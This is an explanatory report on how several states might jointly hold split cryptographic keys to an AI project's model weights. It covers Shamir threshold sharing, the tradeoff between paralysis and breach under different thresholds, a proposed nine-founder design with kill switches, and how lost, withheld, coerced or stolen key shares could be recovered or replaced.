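# Lost, withheld and coerced keys when several states jointly control an AI system

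## How would several states share the keys to an AI system?

Under joint key control, several governments each hold one piece of the cryptographic keys to an AI system, so that none of them can open or run the system alone. Researchers have proposed it for international AI laboratories, whose members would be building something valuable together without fully trusting each other. But a government can lose its piece, refuse to use it, or be pressured into letting someone else decide how to use it. The other members then need to know whether the system will keep running. No laboratory works this way as of December 2026, so claims about how one would behave rest on evidence of unequal quality from published designs, cryptography and older institutions that share control of something.

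A member state is a government that belongs to the joint project and holds one key share, which is one piece of the key. A host state is a member state with the project's computers or staff on its territory.

### Why the weights matter

Training an AI model fixes a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. The weights fit in a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards or pass it on without further help from its builders. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that trained models are easy to share and that one holder's copy takes nothing away from another's. Chips are physical objects, so they are much easier to track. Theft of the weights is also a concern. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025),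 in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research institute RAND that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without a government's help.

A state that is only a customer is in a much weaker position than one that holds the model's weights. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, in effect confirmed this to parliament when she was asked about two Anthropic models that all users had lost after a US export-control decision. The partners in a joint project might well want their own copies for this reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes one such project, predicts this and adds that running the model at several sites could be faster and more efficient. But a state with a readable copy can run the model by itself, so the states no longer share control of it.

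The usual solution is to encrypt the file, which scrambles it so that only someone with the right key, a secret number far shorter than the file, can turn it back into working weights. The partners can then store the scrambled file wherever they like, but they still have to protect the key. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, observed that encrypting the key as well only changes the problem. If the partners keep a single copy of the key in a safe, a fire, a death or an act of sabotage could put it out of reach, and each extra copy is one more that could be stolen.

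Encryption also protects the weights only while they are in storage. Chips need readable weights to run the model, so any scheme of this kind depends on whether the operator can extract them from the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes locking the weights to particular chips. Each chip has its own private key inside a protected enclosure, so no other chip can decrypt the weights. The paper also describes splitting the model between two data centres. One holds most of the weights and the other holds a small but crucial part, such as a single layer, so the model produces no output unless both take part.

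### Splitting a key

Ordinary locks are a poor way to share control among several parties. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. The smallest solution needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

Shamir's method needs one number per person. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 2, and draws the line y = 5 + 2x, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret. State A receives the point (1, 7), state B receives (2, 9) and state C receives (3, 11). If B's share is lost, A and C can still combine their points. The line rises 4 over two steps, so its slope is 2, and moving one step back from A's point gives the secret, 7 − 2 = 5. A cannot recover the secret alone, because a line through a single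 point can cross the axis anywhere.

Even a partial hint about the secret key would be dangerous, so Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which makes numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With the prime 13, A's share is compatible with all thirteen possible secrets, and each corresponds to exactly one slope of the line. Because the slope was chosen at random, all thirteen are equally likely, and A has learned nothing about the secret.

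Larger groups use a curve in place of the line. The secret D becomes the constant term of a random polynomial of degree k − 1,

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

and the n shares are q(1), q(2) and so on up to q(n). Any k points fix the curve and so reveal D. With k − 1 points every value of D remains equally likely. This is the k-of-n threshold: any k shares suffice to act, and fewer do not.

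The states can add a share for a new member without changing the existing ones, as long as the threshold k stays the same. They can also draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out new shares, after which stolen old shares no longer combine with the new ones. And they can give an important member several shares. In Shamir's example, a company president holds three shares and can sign alone, while it takes three ordinary executives to sign.

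He also wrote that a group of mutually suspicious people would like to act by consent, but that the veto this gives each member "can paralyze the activities of the group". Choosing k and n determines how large a majority must be to act and how large a minority must be to block action. That minority, called the blocking coalition, has n − k + 1 members.

### Two kinds of key

A decryption key makes the weights readable, while a signing key produces a digital signature, a number attached to an instruction, which a machine checks before carrying out the instruction. The company in Shamir's example signs its cheques this way. Each executive carries a card with one share of the key. The signing device briefly builds the key from any three cards, then destroys it, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge a signature. In an AI project, the signed instruction might be to start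 a training run or to load a model onto a set of chips.

If a signing key leaks or too many of its shares are lost, the project can generate a new key and set its machines to reject the old one, provided somebody still has the authority to do so. But replacing a decryption key does not stop someone who has already copied the readable weights from using them. If too few shares of the decryption key survive and nobody kept a readable copy of the weights or a spare key, the weights are lost and the project would have to train the model again.

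Shamir's cheque device briefly holds the whole key, which is a problem if nine governments are sharing it and each cares who controls the device. *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, from the US standards institute NIST, covers newer schemes that avoid this. The parties sign or decrypt by computing jointly on their shares, and the key stays split throughout. They can also generate the key jointly, so that no one person ever has to know it. The field is still settling, and in January NIST (2026) called for public submissions of such schemes as reference material. These schemes protect only the key, so a joint decryption still leaves readable weights on somebody's computers.

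### The nine-founder design

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most concrete plan for dividing an AI project's keys among states in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill bases his plan on Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly built communications satellites.

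Five of the nine founding states are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because the world's chip supply depends on their industries, giving them some hard power over AI. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

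If the technology allows it, the project encrypts the weights and distributes parts to the founders, so that nobody can decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founders (six of nine) agree. It is not quite clear whether the "parts" are pieces of the weights or of the key. A footnote suggests Shamir's scheme, in which each share is about as large as the thing it protects, so splitting the short key seems the more practical reading. Half of the project's data centres are in the United States and the rest are in other founding states. All have kill switches that the leadership of every founder can access. Here, a kill switch means any way of stopping the project's computers without two-thirds agreement. MacAskill does not specify whether one founder may use it alone, but the analysis below assumes so.

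MacAskill's reasons mostly concern the US. The American data centres are meant to make the project attractive to Washington, and electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there. The encryption and kill switches guard against American defection, for instance if the US created AGI with its partners and then seized the data centres. MacAskill concedes that the US could plausibly reject the kill switches. He credits Lukas Finnveden with a softer variant, in which each founding state owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. This gives much weaker protection, since a state with a small fraction could destroy only that fraction.

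The project also has an ordinary voting system, with votes in proportion to investment, so votes are distributed differently from keys. The US holds 52% of the votes.

| Action | Rule | Can the US do it alone? | Can the US alone block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Simple majority of votes | Yes | Yes |
| Major decision, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights | Two thirds of votes, plus agreement from two thirds of founders | No | Yes |
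| Decrypting the weights | Six of nine founders | No | No |
| Stopping the data centres | Any one founder (assumed) | Yes | No |

The third row is odd because six other founders could open the weights while the US was voting against it, even though no major decision can pass over American objections. Everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes. The six founders would still need somewhere to run the model, and half of the project's computers are on American soil. The draft treaty in the appendix has a different rule for major decisions, which requires two thirds of the votes and no longer requires the founders to agree separately.

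All of this should carry only as much weight as MacAskill gives it. He describes the note as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, does not plan to pursue this line of research, and writes, "I'm sure many of the specifics are wrong". He went into detail to give critics something definite to work on, and this report includes the detail for the same reason.

### Other designs, and what governments have asked for

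In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a joint "start switch", in which chips would begin a large job only if every party had cryptographically signed it. This is signing-key control at the strictest threshold, n of n, so a single missing signature stops the run. They compared it with permissive action links, the locks that require more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon. They called the proposal speculative and said it might be justified only in extreme scenarios. They also raised a strong objection to it. The mechanism prevents any party from going ahead alone, but it gives enormous power to everyone with a veto, and vetoes meant to protect people have often blocked useful things. Veto-holders would also have to know enough about a training run to judge it, and some of those details could be secret.

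*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a milder arrangement, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding an operating licence. It predicts that blocs would seldom do so, and that the possibility would give states that had fallen behind some leverage over the leaders.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) applies joint control to decryption instead, in a scheme called model locking. Chips encrypt the weights during training. The laboratory can train and test its model, but it needs a key from an oversight body to deploy the model or move it elsewhere. That body might be a regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators. In a more advanced version, several parties must authorise the release jointly. The paper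 cites an estimate that this version would take one to five years of research. It also acknowledges that model locking does not stop a laboratory from misusing its own model internally.

So far these remain proposals. European countries have agreed to set up a joint frontier laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, with over €1 billion in initial funding and a start planned for the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. However, its stated purpose is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers rather than to keep the partners in check.

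The broadest political statement of 2026 doesn't propose shared keys either. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to submit to mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They do not propose a joint laboratory or shared control of any model. Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed, which makes at least four of MacAskill's nine. The US, the UK and Japan had not signed when Stanciuc reported on the call in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control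 call* (2026), nor had China.

Japan and the UK signed a later text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November, along with seven other states and nine companies. In it, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training, so the companies themselves operate the shutdown mechanism.

### Lost, withheld and coerced shares

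A share is lost when its holder no longer has it or cannot get at it, for example because a device fails or the only official who knows the passphrase dies. A share is withheld when it is intact but the government holding it has decided not to use it, perhaps because it thinks the model unsafe or wants something in return. A share is coerced when someone else uses force or threats to control what its holder does with it.

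A machine that counts approvals cannot distinguish a lost share from a withheld one, because in both cases an approval fails to arrive. Both therefore count toward the same total of unavailable shares. In the nine-founder design, four unavailable shares cause paralysis, meaning too few are left to reach the threshold. If two shares have already been lost by accident, it takes only two governments to block everything, instead of the usual four. The likelihood of paralysis depends on the threshold, and what stops depends on how the members have built the machines. Lost and withheld shares also need different remedies. A spare copy can replace a lost share, but if it can also be used when a government refuses, that government no longer has a veto.

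Soldiers who surround a building can stop an official from approving an act, which makes one more share unavailable, or they can force the official to approve it. In this design, six shares that are stolen, coerced or used in collusion are enough for a breach, an unauthorised act that the system accepts as valid. If there is a kill switch that any founder can use, coercing one government is enough to stop the computers. A signature made at gunpoint verifies exactly like a willing one, so the cryptography cannot distinguish these cases.

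## How many states should have to agree?

A higher threshold makes a shared key harder to misuse but easier to block. If the key is split into n shares and any k of them are enough to use it, misuse requires k compromised shares (stolen, coerced or used in collusion), while blocking requires n − k + 1 unavailable shares. Raising k by one means an attacker needs one more share and a blocking coalition needs one fewer member.

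How much the founders give up at each step depends on how often shares fail. Suppose that in any year each share has a probability u of becoming unavailable and a probability c of becoming compromised. Suppose also that a failed share stays failed until the end of the year, and that one founder's failure makes another's no more likely. The chances are then binomial sums:

P(paralysis) = Σ C(n, i) uⁱ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n

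P(breach) = Σ C(n, j) cʲ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i shares from n. Each term is the chance that exactly i shares fail, and the sum includes every value of i large enough to cause the damage.

### The nine-founder numbers

No joint AI project has a track record from which to estimate u and c, so the figures here assume 5% for each as an illustration. In MacAskill's six-of-nine design, four missing shares cause paralysis. The chance that four particular founders' shares are the only ones missing is 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁵, or about 0.0005%. There are 126 possible sets of four founders, which brings the chance of exactly four missing shares to 0.061%. Adding the cases with five or more missing shares gives 0.064%, or roughly one year in 1,560.

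| Threshold | Missing shares that cause paralysis | Chance of paralysis | Compromised shares that cause a breach | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 37% | 9 | below 0.00001% |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | 7.1% | 8 | below 0.00001% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 0.84% | 7 | below 0.00001% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 0.064% | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.0033% | 5 | 0.0033% |
| 4 of 9 | 6 | 0.0001% | 4 | 0.064% |

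When five of nine shares are required, the two dangers are equally likely. Shamir recommended this kind of balance, in which n = 2k − 1. The founders can lose four shares and still recover the key, and a thief who then gets four of the remaining five learns nothing about it.

Making the two harms equally likely makes sense only if they are about equally bad, which they probably aren't. Paralysis may end when a minister changes her mind, but nobody can recall a leaked copy of the weights. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for NIST (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), uses two measures for this reason. Reliability is the probability of never failing, which suits irreversible harms such as the leak of a decryption key. Availability is the proportion of time that a service works.

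The table shows roughly how much worse than paralysis a breach would have to be to justify requiring more states. Moving from five of nine to six raises the chance of paralysis by 0.061 percentage points and lowers the chance of a breach by 0.0032 points, which is worthwhile only if the founders consider a breach at least 19 times as bad as paralysis. Moving to seven is worthwhile only if they consider it about 6,900 times as bad. So six of nine is the right choice across a wide range of opinions about the harm, at least with these failure rates. If both rates were 10%, six of nine would have a 0.83% chance of paralysis and a 0.0064% chance of a breach, and the range would narrow to between 9 and 729 times as bad.

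These yearly figures also assume that someone replaces missing and stolen shares every year. If thefts go unnoticed and nobody replaces the shares, after ten years each share has a 40% chance of having been stolen, and there is about a 10% chance that an attacker holds at least six. If the founders distribute new shares every year and erase the old ones, the chance of a breach over the decade is about 0.001%. Missing shares also accumulate, and after ten years without replacements the chance of paralysis would be 52%.

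### Better on one measure, worse on another

Splitting a key can be worse than leaving it with one holder. If a single holder has the same 5% failure rates, the key becomes unavailable in 5% of years and leaks in 5%. If eight of nine holders must agree, the key becomes unavailable in 7.1% of years. If only two of nine must agree, it leaks in 7.1% of years, because a thief can target any of the nine holders and needs only two shares.

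Brandão and colleagues warn against the idea that "a higher threshold directly means higher security". They take the example of a signing key split among three holders, all of whom must take part. Two corrupt holders together still learn nothing about the key, but any one of them can stop every signature by staying silent. With the 5% rates assumed here, the split would cut the chance of a leak from 5% to 0.0125% and raise the chance of a stoppage from 5% to 14%. (A cryptographers' society had to rerun an election in 2025 after losing one of three such shares.)

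A holder can also take part but send a false share. In Shamir's basic scheme, combining six shares of which one is false produces the wrong key, and the result doesn't show who sent the false share. With a seventh share, the holders could try all seven possible sets of six, and only the set without the false share would give the right key. Brandão and colleagues describe verifiable secret sharing, which lets the other holders check each share, so a false share that they catch is no worse than a missing one.

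NIST has since made this concern part of its requirements. In its January call for submissions, NIST tells designers to state which threshold applies to each security property and asks them to explain what breaks when their assumptions fail. Key secrecy always counts as critical, but availability need not, so a design can qualify even if a malicious participant can abort an operation.

The founders would need to read that part closely, because n − k + 1 is the best case. Under a scheme that permits aborts, one founder could agree to a joint decryption and then stop it by misbehaving halfway through, even though eight others were willing. They would then have to work out who was responsible, which some schemes reveal and others don't, and start again without that founder. By October 2026 NIST had gathered 60 preliminary write-ups over three rounds, mostly from academic and industry teams,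 but the full submissions were still to come, so there is no finished NIST evaluation for a joint project to choose from.

### Governments do not fail independently

The four supply-chain states (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are exactly enough to form a blocking coalition. In a Forethought note, MacAskill imagines such countries threatening to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from the US to pressure it into joining the project. If they could coordinate an embargo, they could presumably also agree to refuse to use their keys.

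The Five Eyes states hold five shares, one more than they need to block decryption, but they can't decrypt without at least one supply-chain state. A group can act alone only if the states outside it are too few to block it, so any threshold that gives the four supply-chain states a veto also denies the Five Eyes sole control, and vice versa.

A crude way to allow for blocs is to add one shared event to the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a quarrel in which all four supply-chain states withhold their shares, and the 5% failures occur as before. With a threshold of six of nine, the chance of paralysis then rises from 0.064% to about 1.1%, almost all of it from the quarrel. With five of nine, the chance is lower, at 0.23%, but only because the Five Eyes could then decrypt the weights by themselves. Six is the lowest threshold that prevents this, which seems to me a stronger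 argument for six than anything in the binomial table.

 

Blocs may also form on purpose. The same note proposes that a small group of other democracies agree among themselves before approaching the US, so that they have more bargaining power and can check it more effectively. If the other eight founders stayed together, they could decrypt over American objections even with two of their own shares missing.

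Wars and disasters tend to affect neighbouring states together. A conflict in East Asia could put the Japanese and South Korean shares out of reach in the same week. Two more missing shares would then cause paralysis, and the chance that at least two of the other seven founders' shares are missing is 4.4%.

A founder's chance of refusing depends on the decision, so a fixed 5% rate is a poor estimate. If each founder had an independent 30% chance of opposing a particular deployment, a six-of-nine rule would block it 27% of the time and a seven-of-nine rule 54% of the time. That may be what the threshold is meant to do, although a state that can block a deployment may also use that power to bargain. An attacker will start with the six founders whose security is weakest, rather than choosing at random.

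Hardware is a less obvious common cause. If all nine founders keep their shares on the same model of device, one flaw may expose every share, and a threshold of eight then protects no better than a threshold of five. Brandão and colleagues point out that such an attack could be as easy as one on an unsplit key. They recommend considering diversity at several levels, including operating systems, hardware designs, locations and passwords, but admit that nobody may know how much effort an attack takes until it happens.

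With a six-of-nine threshold, no supplier should serve more than three founders, because a fault that disabled four devices would cause paralysis. The founders therefore need at least three suppliers. Even then, if each supplier serves three founders, one supplier's failure leaves exactly six working shares, the minimum needed, and an attacker who finds flaws in two suppliers' products has enough shares for a breach.

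Some parts of the system don't depend on how many states agree. Brandão and colleagues call these auxiliary components, and they include clocks, random number generators and whatever combines the holders' contributions. If the only machine that can combine the shares is in one host state and that state switches it off, the shares can't be combined, whether five founders agree or nine.

### Counting by group

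A simple count treats New Zealand's share and Japan's as interchangeable. The founders could instead require approvals from particular groups. NIST's call allows such rules if adding an approver to a set that is already sufficient never makes it insufficient. Brandão and colleagues give the example of an organisation that accepts a signature only if someone from each of three groups has signed.

The nine-founder design could require at least two of the six approvals to come from supply-chain states. The Five Eyes would then need two partners instead of one, so a single defector could no longer give them the weights. But any three supply-chain states could block decryption, as could any four founders, so a quarrel involving only three states could stop it. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of paralysis would rise slightly, from 0.064% to 0.10%.

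Adding members also changes the balance between paralysis and breach. If a tenth state received a share and the threshold stayed at six, the chance of paralysis would fall from about 0.064% to 0.0064%, while the chance of a breach would rise from 0.0001% to about 0.0003%. If the threshold stayed at two thirds instead, it would round up to seven of ten, and the chance of paralysis would be 0.10%, slightly higher than with nine founders. A treaty therefore has to say whether the number or the fraction stays fixed when states join.

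### Different thresholds for starting and stopping

A threshold suited to decrypting the weights would be too high for stopping the computers. If six of the nine founders had to approve a halt, any four could keep a dangerous system running by refusing. The nine-founder design avoids this if, as assumed here, any one founder can use the kill switches.

Letting any one founder halt the system risks needless halts. If each founder has a 5% chance each year of halting it wrongly, through a false alarm, a mistake or a stolen credential, a needless halt occurs in about 37% of years. This matches the figure for paralysis when all nine founders must agree, because the computers keep running only if all nine leave the switch alone. Requiring two founders to agree to a halt would cut the figure to 7.1%, and requiring three would cut it to 0.84%.

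Requiring more founders to agree to a halt makes it more likely that the system keeps running in a real emergency. Suppose each of the nine founders has an even chance of noticing the danger and being willing to act. A one-founder rule then fails 0.2% of the time, a two-founder rule 2% and a three-founder rule 9%. The best rule depends mostly on how much harm a needless halt does. If the computers can resume within hours, the one-founder rule's 37% chance of a needless halt may be tolerable. If restarting takes six approvals, a founder who halts the system needs only three allies to keep it halted indefinitely.

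Bitcoin owners face a similar problem, since they want access to their money but can't reverse a theft. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (Swambo, 2022) proposes a vault that delays every withdrawal for a set period, during which the owner or an automated server called a watchtower can reject it. Approving a withdrawal and stopping one follow separate rules, and Swambo argues that this offers a compromise between security and access that ordinary multi-signature systems lack.

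The founders could apply this idea by having six of them approve an action and then giving the others a few days to object. A lost share would no longer count as a refusal, because the action would proceed if the others stayed silent. But if one objection were enough to block it, every founder would have a veto, so the founders might require two or three. Machines that check signed instructions would also have to enforce the delay, because six founders who hold plain Shamir shares of a decryption key can combine them anywhere without waiting.

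Machines that check instructions could also require more approvals when the stakes are higher. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, describes a system for custodians of digital assets in which each member signs an approval and contributes to a one-time code computed from secret shares. A machine acts only if both the signatures and the code are valid. Porechna suggests that the system could require more approvals for larger transactions, though her security analysis covers only a fixed threshold, and each more complex rule would need a separate analysis. An AI project might require three approvals to restart a model it has already tested and six to deploy a new one.

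Once the founders recover a decryption key, they can open everything encrypted with it. To set different thresholds for different models, they would need to encrypt each model under its own key and share those keys separately.

The founders also need a threshold for changing the rules. If decryption takes six approvals but five founders can replace the software that checks them, an attacker needs only five. An emergency procedure with a lower threshold creates the same weakness.

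## What happens when a state loses its key share?

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not read the result of its election because a trustee had lost his part of the decryption key. Members had voted online for a month using Helios, which encrypts every ballot, and three trustees from the election committee each held one part of the key. The IACR called the loss an honest mistake, declared the election void and started a new one with the same candidates and electoral roll (IACR 2025).

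The old rule required all three trustees, so that no two of them could work out the result or read individual votes. The IACR now requires only two, who can therefore do both. *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2018) describes the same choice for three people who share a Bitcoin wallet. If all three must sign, one lost key freezes the money, but if two are enough, any two can rob the third. With the 5% failure rates assumed earlier, the IACR's change cuts the chance of an unreadable election from 14% to 0.7%, but raises the chance that enough shares fall into the wrong hands to open the ballots from 0.0125% to 0.7%.

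A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) suggested having five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt. Two trustees could not open the ballots by themselves, and the election would survive the loss of two shares. At the same failure rates, the chance of three or more trustees colluding and the chance of three or more losing their shares would each be 0.12%. The scheme requires finding two more trustees who look after their keys.

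The IACR could ask its members to vote again. An AI project that loses its weights has to repeat the training.

### What the founders could still recover

If somebody holds a spare copy of the lost share, the founder gets it back and little changes (who could be trusted with a spare is a separate problem). Without a spare, the other founders can rebuild the share if at least six of them have working shares and are willing to help, so a group of nine founders can recover from up to three losses.

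After a fourth loss, only five shares are left, which is too few to rebuild the key, however much computing power the founders have. Unless they have a spare key or an unencrypted copy of the weights, the weights are then permanently lost.

The project may still be able to recover the weights if the model is running when the shares are lost. The chips then hold the weights in readable form, and the project could encrypt them under a new key before anyone switches the machines off. But this works only if the operators can extract the weights from the chips, which a secure design tries to prevent.

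The founders can replace a signing key, but they have to settle who may tell the machines to accept the new one. If the machines accept a new key only when it is approved using six of the old shares, losing four shares blocks the replacement too. If engineers in the host state can install a new key by hand, the project can recover, but the host state can also use this method to take over the project. The founders could require inspectors from several founding states to be present at each installation, but they would have to agree on this before a key needed replacing.

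The founders would also want to learn early that a share has been lost. The IACR found out about its lost share when it tried to count the votes. Founders could test their shares every few months by jointly decrypting a harmless file, with each founder taking part in turn.

### Rebuilding a share without revealing the key

Rebuilding a shared secret reveals it to whoever does the rebuilding, as Wang (2026) points out in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths*. If one founder's device broke and six founders pooled their shares to work out the curve and read off the missing point, whoever did the calculation would learn the whole key to the weights.

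The founders can avoid this with simple arithmetic. In the earlier example, three states hold points on the line y = 5 + 2x and the secret is 5. A's share is 7, B's is 9 and C has lost its share. On any straight line, the value at 3 is twice the value at 2 minus the value at 1, so C's share is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11.

A and B can't simply send C the two terms, −7 and 18. The multipliers are public, so C could work backwards to both shares and find the secret. They hide the terms instead:

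1. A and B agree on a random number that C doesn't know, say 20.
2. A adds it to its term and sends C the result, −7 + 20 = 13.
3. B subtracts it from its term and sends C the result, 18 − 20 = −2.
4. C adds the two messages, 13 − 2 = 11, and has its share back.

C sees only two numbers, and the random number cancels out when C adds them to get its own share. A and B learn nothing about each other's shares, as long as neither can read the other's message to C. Real schemes do the sums modulo a prime, as in Shamir's original method, so that the disguised numbers reveal nothing.

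For the nine founders, suppose that founder m has lost its share and a set H of six others is helping. The missing share is

q(m) = Σ λᵢ q(i), for i in H, where λᵢ = Π (m − j)/(i − j), for every other j in H.

The multipliers λᵢ depend only on who is taking part, so everyone can calculate them. Each pair of helpers agrees on a random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. Six helpers share fifteen such numbers, which all cancel when founder m adds up the messages. A helper who sends a false message would spoil the result, but verifiable secret sharing lets founder m check the restored share before relying on it.

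Repair takes as many willing founders as decryption does. With one share missing, any three of the other eight founders can block the repair, and they may have a reason to, because a missing share makes decryption easier to block. A treaty could oblige founders to help with repairs whatever they think of the model, since they can restore a partner's share without approving any use of the model.

### A lost share may be a stolen one

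In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not open the electronic ballot box for a federal referendum. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) quotes a statement in which the Swiss Federal Chancellery traced the problem to a portable storage medium holding a key needed for decryption. The canton's spokesman said staff had tried three USB sticks, all with the correct code, and none had worked, although the people involved had done the procedure successfully countless times. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) put the number of unreadable votes at 2,048.

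This looked like a hardware fault. Swissinfo reported that the public prosecutor's digital crime unit then found indications of possible electoral fraud, and that the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year. An initial suspicion does not establish sabotage. But even with the sticks in hand, the canton couldn't say at first whether the cause was an accident or a crime, and a founder whose device has vanished would know even less.

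At the 5% rates, one missing share that nobody replaces raises the chance of paralysis over the following year from 0.064% to 0.58%. If a thief has that share, the chance of a breach also rises, from 0.0001% to 0.0015%, because the thief needs only five of the other eight.

Most losses are probably accidental. In their 2019 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that lost keys had made about 4 million bitcoins permanently inaccessible, while thieves had taken some 980,000 from exchanges. Governments are more careful than many Bitcoin owners, but they also attract more capable thieves. Replacing shares is a small burden compared with losing control of the weights, so it makes sense to treat every loss as a theft.

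If a founder's share may have been stolen, the founders need to change all the shares while keeping the secret the same, which they can do without anyone seeing the secret. The repair described above isn't enough, because it gives the founder back the same number that the thief may have.

In the three-state example, each state picks a random line that starts at zero and sends every state the line's value at the recipient's position. Suppose the slopes are 1, 4 and −2, which add up to 3. A's share then rises by 3, B's by 6 and C's by 9. The new shares are 10, 15 and 20, which lie on the line y = 5 + 5x, so the secret is still 5. A thief with C's old share of 11 who later steals A's new share of 10 would calculate a secret of 9.5.

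This protection depends on every founder deleting its old share and the messages used to refresh it. If old shares survive in archives, a thief who already has one needs to find only five more. A founder that is offline during the refresh comes back with a share that no longer works, so a refresh during a crisis can turn a temporary absence into another lost share. The other founders can repair that share later if six of them took part in the refresh.

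Issuing new shares does not shut out someone who already has the whole key. Wang notes that if someone obtains the root secret behind a set of digital assets, the only way to shut them out is to move the assets to a new root secret. For an AI project, this means encrypting the weights under a new key and destroying every copy encrypted under the old one. Even then, a thief who has both the old key and an old encrypted copy can read the weights.

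Someone could exploit the repair procedure by posing as New Zealand's officials, reporting a lost device and receiving a working share. The other founders would have to confirm the report in a way that doesn't depend on the missing device, such as a meeting between known officials.

### Restoring a secret or restoring control

The broadest evidence on recovery comes from digital money. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026), a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", compared 77 systems for recovering cryptographic keys. Most were designed for people who look after their own digital wallets.

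The survey distinguishes restoring a secret, where the owner gets back the same key or the same share of it, from restoring control, where the old key stays lost and the owner receives a new one with the same powers. Of the systems surveyed, 38 restore secrets, 16 restore control and 16 do some of both. The other seven are forensic tools and studies of requirements.

Founders who lose the decryption key have to recover it, because nothing else can decrypt the file. If they lose a signing key, they can either recover it or replace it with a new one, and replacing it is usually safer if the old key may have been stolen. The old key then has to be removed from every machine, because any data centre that is missed would still accept commands from whoever holds that key.

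Becerra Sanchez and colleagues also found that every method of recovering a key shifts trust to someone or something else. Systems that split a key rely on the holders being independent and available, and hardware systems rely on the device and its maker. In the nine-founder design, much of the trust would shift to the officials who decide whether a report of loss is genuine.

The survey also found that making recovery easier tends to open a route to abuse. Extra helpers, backups and office procedures all prevent permanent loss, but they also give an attacker more people to bribe, deceive or threaten. Collusion comes up in the records of 22 systems and coercion in only eight. The survey treats the coercion count as a lower bound because designers seldom model coercion formally, which is a serious gap for governments.

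Designers have also given little thought to what happens after a recovery. In 46 of the 77 systems, the owner ends up with the same secret or an equivalent one. Only two are recorded as ending with new shares or a new set of holders, which is what the founders would want after a possible theft.

There is even less evidence from real users, since only three of the 77 systems come with a user study. In the study closest to a divided key, 18 people each gave physical shares to five confidants and later had to collect any three of them. This worked, but arranging it could take days or weeks. The participants were students, and nobody was robbing or threatening them. Governments have couriers and duty officers who could speed up the collection, but their lawyers would want to review the request first.

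### When silence lowers the threshold

Once four founders' shares are gone, repair is impossible, and the remaining five might want a lower threshold. Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs* (2018), a plain-language account by the researchers who studied this problem, begins with three business partners who own a large stock of Bitcoin. They want every payment to require all three signatures, but they don't want to lose everything if one of them dies in a car crash. Dividing the key can't achieve both, because if two partners can reach the money whenever the third share is missing, they can pretend that it is missing.

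The researchers' solution is to make the two partners prove it. A sealed part of a computer chip, which none of the partners can tamper with, holds a key that can also move the money. It uses this key only in the following procedure:

1. Two partners declare that the third has disappeared, and a challenge to her appears on Bitcoin's public ledger.
2. She has a fixed time to answer by spending a tiny sum with her own key, which the researchers call a life signal.
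3. If she answers, the transaction that would remove her becomes invalid.
4. If the deadline passes in silence, the other two can move the money without her.

Zhang and colleagues built this and tried it on Bitcoin's test network with a deadline of about 24 hours. A user whose partners falsely claimed she had disappeared answered in time and kept her place, and one who really had disappeared lost hers. Under such a rule, the IACR's other two trustees could have counted the votes about a day after challenging the third, who no longer had a key and so could not have answered.

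Suppose that any three of four holders can act together, and one disappears. The three who are left must now all agree before they can act. Lowering the threshold to two of three would be unfair to them, because two could then act against the third. Zhang and colleagues therefore forbid it. They allow a lower threshold only when the existing one can no longer be met, and then everyone who remains must agree.

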